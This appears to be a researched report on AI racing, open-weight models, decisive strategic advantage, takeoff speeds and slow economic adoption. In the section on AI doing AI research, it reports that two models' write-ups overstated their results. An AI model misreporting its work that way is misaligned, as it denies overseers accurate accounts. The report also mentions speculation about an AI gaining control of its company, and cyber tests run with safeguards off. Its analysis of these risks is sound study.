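# AI as a slowly spreading technology, and whether open models calm the AI race

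## The argument and the terms it uses

Politicians, journalists and AI companies commonly describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between a handful of companies, most of them American, and between the two states behind them, the United States and China. Some writers think that no company or country can gain a lasting hold over the others by reaching some level of AI first, and that the benefits of AI come slowly, as firms and public bodies learn to use it. A number of developers, chiefly Chinese ones, let anyone download models that are nearly as good as the best ones on sale. This raises the question of whether free models take away the reason to race if no one can win outright.

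In this report, a developer is racing if it develops AI faster, or with less care, than it would if no rival could get ahead. Moving quickly is not enough to count as racing, because a company without competitors might still improve its models quickly if customers pay for better ones. Even a slow company is racing if fear of a rival makes it skip safety tests.

The word "free" also needs care. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the model can predict and write text. An open-weight model, such as Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot AI or Alibaba's Qwen, has trained weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Customers can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, only through its developer's service or a licensed host, and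 they never receive the weights.

Open-weight is a weaker condition than open-source. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* places open-weight models between closed and open-source ones because the developer publishes the weights but withholds the methods used to produce them. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, describes a spectrum, with Nvidia's Nemotron models partway along it because Nvidia releases much but not all of their training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the usual definition of open source requires. A customer can mostly ignore these omissions, since the weights are enough to run the model and stop paying a closed developer, but they matter more to a rival who wants to train the next model.

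Open-weight models are free to download, but running them costs money. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and whoever runs it must own or rent the hardware. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, tried it and was not convinced that it was cheap to run, as he wrote in a post that onusoz (2026) reproduced. Other models need far less hardware. Meta's Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers, according to the analyst Nick Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*. Open-weight models therefore threaten to bring about commoditization, in which competing products become interchangeable and their price falls towards cost. The price does not fall to zero, because somebody still charges for the computing. Moonshot can go on selling subscriptions and access after other companies start to host K3, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in Scientific American's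 *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

### What a frontier developer buys and sells

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Its main expense is computing power, meaning the chips and data centers it uses to train models and answer customers' requests. It also pays for researchers and training data. It earns money by selling subscriptions to individuals and companies, and access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. API customers pay by the amount of text the model takes in and produces.

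Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing reported revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion, or about 55 cents of every dollar earned. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy more compute at roughly $800 billion, nearly fifty times that half-year's revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that these commitments bind Anthropic while its customers can leave at any time. A good, cheap substitute is dangerous to a company in this position, but it is less clear that the company could respond by slowing down, since it owes the money either way.

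As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in AI capability. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first in October on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. Open-weight models follow some months later. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days an open-weight model takes to reach an earlier frontier score. On December 3, it put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The lag varies by skill, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a longer one in cybersecurity. Sales are more lopsided than capability. *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (World Economic Forum, 2026), whose author works for an open-weight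 developer, says three providers account for about 88% of the AI that US enterprises use in production through APIs.

### The argument in five steps

The commercial prize is the profit and market position that a developer expects from being ahead, and the strategic prize is the military or political power that a state or developer expects from it. The largest strategic prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The technology writer Dan Wang's *2025 letter* describes two routes to it that people in Silicon Valley have in mind: an AI that cripples an adversary's military command through cyberattack, or one that keeps improving itself until nobody can catch up.

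This idea has had consequences. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how it took hold among US officials after the release of ChatGPT, along with the expectation that human-level AI was near and would arrive suddenly. Policy then settled on slowing China by restricting its access to chips. If the officials were right, free models hardly matter, because no government gives up a chance at lasting dominance over a fall in the price of chatbots. An argument that open-weight models calm the race therefore has to start by disposing of the decisive advantage. It runs like this:

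1. Capabilities spread too fast for a lead to be decisive. Rivals draw on the same ideas and the same pool of researchers. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.
2. Value comes from adoption, and adoption is slow. AI changes an economy through diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across firms, public bodies and households.
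3. So the prize is commercial. A developer that gets ahead can hope for profit and market position, but not for power over everyone else.
4. Open-weight models shrink that prize. Customers will pay a closed developer only for what its model adds to the one they can download.
5. A smaller prize means less racing. A developer that expects to earn less from being first has less reason to hurry or to take risks.

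Slow adoption itself calms the race somewhat, because a three-month lead is worth less if customers need ten years to reorganize around the technology than if they switch overnight.

The most doubtful step in the argument is the jump to a commercial prize. Even if no lead is decisive and adoption takes decades, a state might still want better weapons or better intelligence than its neighbor for the next two years, and it might pay a lot for them. Sam Roggeveen makes the related point in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* that the Second World War would have gone differently had Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union built the atomic bomb first, though in the Cold War it mattered less who came second or third. Whether a temporary lead is worth racing for depends on what the rivals expect to do to each other while it lasts.

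### Who holds which step

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, argue for the first two steps. They think that too many people know how to build these systems for any country to keep the knowledge to itself, and that the benefits will take decades to arrive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* lists some of the obstacles, including the need to build products, change how organizations work and deal with regulation. In a 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that they expect slow effects even if AI capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Fast economic change would therefore be evidence against their view, but a run of impressive models is not. They also grant that a reader can accept their economics without sharing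 their optimism about safety, and the five steps need only the economics.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor draw on, studies the role of general-purpose technologies in the history of great powers. Many sectors use these technologies, such as electricity, and they keep improving. Ding argues that countries have gained most from them by using them widely, regardless of who invented them. His argument directly supports the emphasis on adoption. It supports the claim about leads less directly, by implying that the moment of invention matters less.

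Wang explicitly rejects the idea of a decisive advantage. Chinese developers trail American ones, but not by years, so he expects them to follow closely unless the advantage is decisive at once. He also faults American companies for having no serious plan to get AI into use across society, which he thinks will take extensive legal and regulatory reform. He still sees a contest between states rather than one about profit, though a longer contest than the race for a decisive advantage. He wants the United States to "win the AI future", and he observes that China, as the world's manufacturer, could use AI to produce more drones and munitions.

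Others who doubt that the AI race has a finish line also still see a competition. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, questions the belief that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, wins a permanent advantage, but he calls the competition with China real. An open letter on open-weight models that Microsoft (2026) published in August keeps American leadership as the goal but proposes to judge it by how far AI spreads into every sector, not by one frontier model.

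The steps of the argument about open-weight models come from people with different worries. In *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, jessicata (2024) uses a simple model of a company whose closed AI model competes with a free one. The post concludes that a better open model "reduces the incentive to race, or does nothing". The company in the model cares only about revenue, so jessicata assumes, without arguing, that the race is for commercial gain. A commenter on the post noticed this and objected that open models could weaken the profit motive while strengthening a government's reasons to compete.

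Ball reaches much the same conclusion as jessicata but dislikes it. In his July 2026 post about Kimi K3, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they deter capital spending on AI, and he wondered why people who want faster progress cheer for them. He works for a company whose prices such models undercut, though that doesn't make his argument wrong. onusoz replied sarcastically that nothing holds back progress like the open sharing of science. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports a related fear among investors, which concerns only profits. They worry that capable and much cheaper open models will commoditize the whole business of selling models and ruin the leaders' margins.

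Lambert comes nearest to making the whole argument. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, an essay from July 2026, he agrees with Ball that strong open-weight models leave closed developers with less profit to reinvest, and that investors who see lower long-run value in those companies will put in less money. He expects this to delay the most transformative models somewhat, and he is glad of it. He also thinks it takes an extremely long time for nearly every business to build its own specialized tools, which is the kind of adoption open-weight models allow. But he wants American companies to keep making the best models so that the United States can steer the technology and its values, which is a strategic reason to stay ahead whatever happens to profit margins. His claim is also about the pace of progress, which is not quite the same as racing, because a poorer company may train its models more slowly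 and still cut corners on safety.

None of these writers accepts all five steps, and none argues at length for the third, which has to connect the other four. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* comes closest to defending it. Narayanan and Kapoor observed there that AI companies were reluctantly accepting the hard work of building products and winning users, instead of racing to superintelligence and counting on it to remove every obstacle. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing for investors a year later, however, the core of the company's business plan is recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

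## Whether a lead in AI can be decisive

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who has argued both sides of this question, writes that a decisive strategic advantage must be enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". A stronger economy or a better air force falls well short of that. Having the advantage is also different from using it, since a government might be able to subdue everyone else but choose not to, or try and fail. People who talk about winning the AI race often mean only that they want to stay ahead of China for some years, and an argument that AI won't give anyone a decisive advantage may not rule out that kind of lead.

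### The comparison with the atomic bomb

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison to the atomic bomb that people tend to make when they expect one country to win AI outright. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) lacks two things that made the bomb a milestone. The bomb's explosion proved that the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program, had succeeded, and the bomb affected the war within weeks. With AGI, people can't agree on whether it has arrived. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI and others saw a modest improvement, but neither verdict gave a business or a government a reason to act differently. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't expect a sudden change in the balance of power, because they think economies adopt AI slowly.

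A lead can grow gradually until it is overwhelming, so the lack of a clear threshold matters less than they suggest. By the late nineteenth century, European armies could defeat almost anyone outside Europe, though no one can name the year in which they became able to. The argument that AI's impact will be slow is stronger, at least for economic power.

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander says he thinks AI is more like stealth bombers than nuclear weapons. A country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, but when the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies still had planes that were only slightly worse and slightly easier to see. Similarly, an AI developer two years behind still has a model, but a worse one. Alexander also compares AI to electricity, cars and computers. Thomas Edison and Henry Ford got rich, but every developed country ended up with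 the technology, and the balance of power hardly changed.

That is true of the developed countries but less true of everyone else, as Kokotajlo (2019) points out in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. Over two centuries, a handful of technologically advanced nations divided most of the world between them. Industrial technology let Britain, France and Germany dominate places that were far behind, but it never let Britain dominate the other two, which were close behind it. Alexander's examples therefore show that a lead over a close follower tends not to be decisive. China is a close follower today, and the disagreement is mostly about whether it could fall far behind.

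The history of the atomic bomb gives little support to the idea that winning a race brings a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb, so the United States had a monopoly for a while. In that time it did not conquer the Soviet Union or stop the Soviet program. Germany had surrendered before the first test, although Alexander writes that the short period of dominance was enough to win the Second World War. There had not been much of a race against Germany either, because the Nazi government considered a crash program and decided against it, partly because its physicists expected to need three or four years and partly because it wanted the materials and workers for other weapons.

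Anyone who wants to race for AGI should be able to say what happens afterwards. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks supporters of a race to suppose that the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China, then stands by while China catches up. It's hard to see what the United States would have won. To make a temporary lead permanent, it would have to do something to its rivals while it was still ahead, and few advocates of racing say what that would be.

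### How capability spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor count hundreds of thousands of people with the skills to work on AI, most of them in private companies rather than government laboratories, and conclude that nobody can keep secrets on that scale. The number is a little misleading, because far fewer people know the details of what Anthropic or OpenAI did last month, and those are the secrets that would matter. But a follower can do without most of those details, because it can gain capability in several other ways.

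Publication is the most ordinary of these, since a paper makes a method available to every developer at once. The leading companies withhold so much that outsiders have to guess how much computing went into their models. Even so, catching up seems to take far less computing than leading. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and, more speculatively, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 150 for GPT-5, a difference within the margin of error. If the estimates are anywhere near right, Moonshot reached a similar score with roughly a tenth of the computing.

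Knowledge also spreads when people move. Wang notes that a large share of the researchers in American AI laboratories earned degrees at Chinese universities, and that some may go home. American companies can pay them ten times as much and give them far more computing power, but the researchers face uncertainty about immigration, and some prefer life in Shanghai. Wang gives the example of Qian Xuesen, a professor at the California Institute of Technology who built missiles for China after the United States deported him early in the Cold War.

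Distillation is the channel that most worries US officials. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer never sees the stronger model's weights, but it gets worked examples that people would take a long time to write by hand. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competing models.

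On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply Chinese developers with training data. Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who called distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers told it that distillation was one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026).

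How long a lead can last depends partly on how much distillation contributes, which is disputed. A follower can distill only a model it can query, so if the official is right, an American developer could lengthen its lead considerably by screening its customers or keeping its best model to itself. Those measures would reduce the company's sales and gain it little time if Chinese developers mostly rely on their own research.

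Downloadable weights are the hardest channel to close. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer can't withdraw a model once people have copies, and that users can remove its safeguards. But the best models are all closed, so the models people can download are some months behind. Open weights help the rest of the world catch up with Moonshot more than they help Moonshot catch up with Anthropic.

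A government can download an open model in an afternoon and still lack the data centers to run a million copies of it. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarizes a later essay in which Alexander estimated the American advantage in computing power at about ten times and thought export policy could raise it to thirty or lower it to 1.7. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains why computing power could matter more than the quality of the models. If AI becomes able to do most jobs, the amount of AI a country can run will determine its economic power much as the size of its workforce does now, even if no country dominates.

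Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss export controls because they widen the gap between American and Chinese models by a few months at most. That may well be true, but a country with ten times as many chips as another would still have an advantage if both had the same model. The American lead in chips is probably the best reason to think that an American lead in AI could outlast the spread of ideas, although Wang doubts that the lead in chips is secure. The United States has been selling China chips close to the best available, and China generates more than two and a half times as much electricity as the United States.

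### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI's main estimate for 2026 is that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months on average. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the strongest open-weight model available and measured the time back to the last date when the world's strongest model was not clearly better. A closed model counted as clearly better if the open one beat it in fewer than 5% of simulated reruns of the scoring. This test favors the open model, and when Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average gap grew to six months. The gap in scores averaged eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Frontier models have gained roughly 15 points a year since 2024, so eight points is also about six months of progress.

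Epoch found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. They have kept pace with a fast-moving frontier but haven't narrowed the gap.

Other estimates of the lag are both shorter and longer. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found on June 17, 2026 that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model at the time scored 60 on the index used, well ahead of GLM-5.2's 51. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, which developers cannot see in advance. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and Epoch suspects that open-weight developers do this more, so the private figures are probably closer to what a user would notice.

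In cybersecurity, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry measured a lag of 6 to 7 months in October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about 7 months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

Leads among the top models are shorter still. Graylin cites 2025 usage data from the coding tool Cursor, in which the most popular model changed nearly every month. Together, these figures suggest that the leading model is normally three to ten months ahead of the free models and perhaps a few weeks ahead of its nearest closed rival.

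All of these measurements leave out unreleased models, a limitation Epoch acknowledges. Closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, and outsiders can't test them. The gap between Anthropic's and Moonshot's best models could therefore be much larger than the gap between the models they sell.

### How a short lead could still be enough

A four-month lead is small if AI improves about as fast next year as it did this year. The case that a lead could be decisive depends on progress speeding up. Its supporters expect AI to take over the work of improving AI, so that each generation builds the next one faster. They call the shift from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level a takeoff, and they disagree about whether it would take days or years.

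Alexander made an exception to his own argument for the fastest kind of AI progress. In his example, China might be six months ahead of the United States when Americans go to bed, and have fusion power and starships by morning. In that case, whoever crossed the threshold first would have won. He was skeptical that this could happen while computing power remained the limit on progress. He also thought the exception was a weak argument for hurrying. If a system rewrites itself many times overnight, its makers have no chance to check that it still does what they want, so the decisive advantage might belong to the AI. If AI is an ordinary technology, a delay for safety does little harm. Alexander complained that people treat AI as an ordinary technology but still claim that a delay would be too harmful to accept.

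He later helped Kokotajlo and three others write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, arrives in 2027. By Wang's account, the group's median forecast was already later than 2027 at publication, and they pushed their dates back within six months. The scenario's mechanism matters more than its date. According to *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, skeptics expect two kinds of bottleneck to slow a takeoff. A shortage of chips and other inputs limits how fast AI can improve, and the time it takes to build factories and change regulations limits how fast AI can transform the economy. Under both limits, AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, and gets smarter again, over decades. *AI 2027* disputes the first bottleneck. If AI researchers can find better algorithms for existing chips, they can improve AI a great deal before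 any new factory opens. Slow adoption in the rest of the economy would not prevent this "software-only singularity".

A takeoff can also be fast without being sudden. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman a year later. Each step is gradual, but a government that needs four years to respond would act only after all of them had happened.

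Kokotajlo's 2019 essay is the most careful argument that a takeoff like this could produce a decisive lead. He starts from a prediction by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He thinks a thirty-year lead would have been decisive in the original Industrial Revolution. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and Germany in 1939 could probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. Sped up that much, a thirty-year lead becomes a lead of between three years and about four months. Technology companies sometimes get that far ahead, and Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage this way at 30% or more.

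Kokotajlo argues that one project could gain a decisive lead without out-inventing the rest of the world combined. If each project can use its own secret discoveries plus everything published, the project with the most secrets is ahead of every other, even if the others together discover much more. During the Industrial Revolution, England tried to keep its machines secret and failed, because smugglers and entrepreneurs had a whole economy to steal from. A company guarding its secrets for a year or two has an easier job. If the followers pool their secrets to catch up, they have formed another project, which could gain a decisive lead of its own.

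In his later review, Kokotajlo wrote of this argument, "My original argument was wrong." He had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the second-placed company makes 100 discoveries a year and the leader is 100 discoveries, or one year, ahead. Suppose also that a decisive lead is 3,000 discoveries, or thirty years of work at this speed. If everyone then speeds up thirtyfold, the rival makes 3,000 discoveries a year. A one-year lead would now be decisive, but the leader's 100 extra discoveries are worth only twelve days. To be a year ahead, it has to make another 2,900 discoveries that its rival lacks.

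Whether a lead in AI can be decisive depends on where the speed of progress comes from. If each company relies entirely on its own discoveries, a company with a one-year lead goes through the same acceleration a year before its rival and stays a year ahead. If 90% of the discoveries are public, they speed up both companies at once, and the lead in time shrinks sharply. The more widely progress is shared, the less likely a decisive lead becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor say something very similar.

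Kokotajlo kept some of his original view. He guessed that a company responsible for 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He also agreed with a commenter that spying and leaks are unlikely to speed up as much as research does, so secrets would be easier to keep than in earlier periods. He doubted that a company would have to fight a government, because it could gain control of one through lobbying and subterfuge, perhaps after its own AI had gained control of the company.

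One of his 2019 assumptions has since become less convincing. He expected leading companies to "go quiet" during a takeoff and live off investors' money, as Google's AI laboratory DeepMind was then doing while losing roughly a billion dollars a year. Anthropic needs customers' money to pay for the computing power it has committed to buy, so it can't go quiet completely, but it could sell one model and do its research with a better one.

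### AI that does AI research

Researchers can now measure the speedup, but their measurements disagree. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate, and the company has an incentive to report a high figure because it is preparing to sell shares.

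Epoch AI gave two models a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). They had to invent a training method as good as one they had not seen, which human researchers had recently found. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models got further without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

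Both findings can be true, because much of research is writing code, running experiments and working out why they failed, and a model may lead that kind of work without having good ideas. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would take 74% as long as before, a speedup of about 1.35 times. A tenfold speedup, the bottom of Kokotajlo's range, would require AI to do 90% of the work. On this evidence, the leading companies were nowhere near a takeoff in the summer of 2026, though they were much nearer than in February. AI's share of the work rose from 1% to 26% in six months and could rise much further in another six. Epoch's experiment suggests that the rise might stall when the remaining work is coming up with good ideas.

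An acceleration would also have to be uneven across companies to produce a decisive lead. Anthropic and OpenAI have models of about the same strength, so if AI speeds up research at one company, it probably does so at the other. Followers can use open-weight models in the same way, some months later and with fewer chips. The dangerous case is a company that makes a breakthrough in automated research and keeps it secret, because its rivals couldn't distill the model and the breakthrough wouldn't show up in any public index.

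Narayanan and Kapoor admit they could be wrong about self-improvement and want early warning systems for it. Kokotajlo wants something similar on a larger scale. In *AI 2040*, a policy plan he wrote with many co-authors and discussed with Lawfare, the United States and China open their AI research to each other enough that neither has to fear the other is secretly racing ahead.

### What a few months are worth to an attacker

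Slow adoption protects the world from sudden economic upheaval. It offers much less protection against attack, because an attacker does not have to wait for hospitals and insurance companies to reorganize. Hacking is the clearest example, because one capable team with one model can start immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI for later when they argued against treating AGI as a milestone, so their argument does not settle how much slow adoption protects against attack.

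AISI has watched this capability grow over 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the hardest network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience.

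This is a problem for Alexander's comparison with stealth bombers. GPT-5.6 Sol may be only slightly worse than its successors, but it failed against this network and they succeeded every time. Many small improvements in a model can add up to an abrupt change in what it can break into. The two AISI results are eight months apart, and the open-weight models trail by about 4 to 7 months. A country that depended on them could have tools that still worked only on weak networks when its rival could already enter hardened ones.

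That is far from dominating the world. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders fought back, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. To cripple a rival's military command, an attacker would have to break into many defended systems at once, without a rehearsal, and a nuclear-armed rival could retaliate if even part of the attack failed. No published test comes close to showing that a model can do this.

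A lead of a few months has more modest uses. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model with the same abilities and no safeguards. An intelligence agency can use the same months to get into a rival's networks before the rival makes those repairs. Some of what it gains will outlast the lead, because it will still have the files it copied after the rival's models catch up.

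## How AI becomes economic value, and how fast

An intelligence agency can start using a better model within days. Hospitals, insurers and factories take longer, and the commercial value of a short lead in AI depends partly on how long they take.

### From a new method to a changed workplace

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Researchers find new methods, companies build products from them, people and firms start using the products, and organizations and laws adapt. Progress at one stage doesn't automatically carry over to the next. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure. Benchmarks, the standard tests of models, measure methods. To judge a product, researchers have to check whether professionals work better with it. Surveys track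 early use, and adaptation shows up only in economic statistics. Most news about AI progress is about benchmarks, which measure only the first stage.

Methods improve fastest, but Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers slow that progress by crowding around popular ideas. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, yet for decades the field neglected neural networks, the basis of today's models. The crowding argument is the weakest part of their account, since models have improved quickly while nearly everyone worked on the same design, the transformer. But their conclusion doesn't depend on slow progress in methods.

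Turning a method into a product takes longer when mistakes do more harm. The program AlphaZero needed only hours to become better at chess than any person, because it learned by playing against itself and losing did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions and collect better data. That loop took more than two decades, because a car can't safely learn by crashing. Most products fall in between. An AI agent that books travel doesn't put lives at risk, but a business can't accept many wrong bookings, so a model may be capable of a task long before it is reliable enough to sell. Products also need knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how a particular company handles an awkward customer. Developers may have to learn it separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

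At the next stage, users have to learn what a product is good for and when to distrust it. Many never learn this. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Developers try to help customers learn. For example, OpenAI has sent engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalized advice about pesticides.

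Where errors do serious harm, caution slows adoption further, often for good reason. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in internal tests, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still used simple statistical techniques that were decades old.

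Adaptation is slowest because no single user can complete it. Air traffic controllers still depend on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernizing are obvious. In law, a firm that argues its cases better with AI gains little if its opponents do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that earlier software already sped up, while regulation or other outside constraints still delay the rest.

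### How factories took up electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories worked before electrification. A steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that ran the length of the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

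The first two stages went quickly. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. Two years later Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee, introduced a reliable motor of more than one horsepower.

Factory owners first adopted electricity in the least disruptive way, by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor and keeping the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. An owner could save money this way, for instance by bringing in power from a distant river, but work inside the mill didn't change. In 1900, steam engines still supplied about 80% of the capacity for driving machinery in American manufacturing.

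Factories adapted to electric motors in steps. Engineers first gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Later they put a motor on every machine, an arrangement called unit drive, which finally let factories do without the shafts. David and Wright (2003) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that owners could then place machines in the order in which materials passed through them. They could also build single-story factories with lighter walls, since the walls no longer had to support the shafting, and rearrange one department without stopping the others.

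Manufacturing productivity began to grow much faster almost forty years after Edison opened his first power station. By Devine's figures, output per hour of work rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, and by 72% between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright report that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industrial groups.

The owners who waited had good reason to, since their old plants still worked and replacing them did not pay. Utility power became much cheaper only from about 1914, and the good investment climate of the 1920s then made it easier to build new factories. David and Wright also warn against crediting electricity with the whole surge. Mass immigration, which had brought more than a million people a year to the United States, ended with the First World War and the laws that followed. After 1920 real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, and employers chose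 workers more carefully and tried harder to keep them.

Steam had been slow as well. According to an IMF article (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that its gains came only after 1830, more than half a century after James Watt's engine went on sale. At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to affect it much.

Part of this delay should be shorter for AI, because a company can try a language model right away without scrapping a building. But reorganizing the work may take as long as ever, and most of the factories' gains came from that reorganization. If cheap power sped up electrification, cheap open-weight models could do the same for AI adoption. They would then shorten the delay that makes a technical lead unimportant, which is a problem for an argument that relies on both open models and the delay.

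### Ding's theory of national power

If the value of a technology comes from adoption, adoption should also help determine which countries get ahead. An older view among political scientists, called leading-sector theory, gives priority to invention. According to this theory, a country rises above its rivals by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries and earning monopoly profits from them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner as writing that great powers have become dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors." A government that applies this theory to AI has a strong reason to race its rivals to develop it.

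Ding (2021) proposed an alternative in his Oxford doctoral thesis, which he developed into the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He thinks no country can monopolize a technology as broad as electricity, so rivals can all get the main inventions. The country that pulls ahead uses them in the most industries, because modest gains across a whole economy add up to more than a large gain in one industry. Widespread use in turn depends on ordinary engineers, who know how to fit the technology to a textile mill or a bank.

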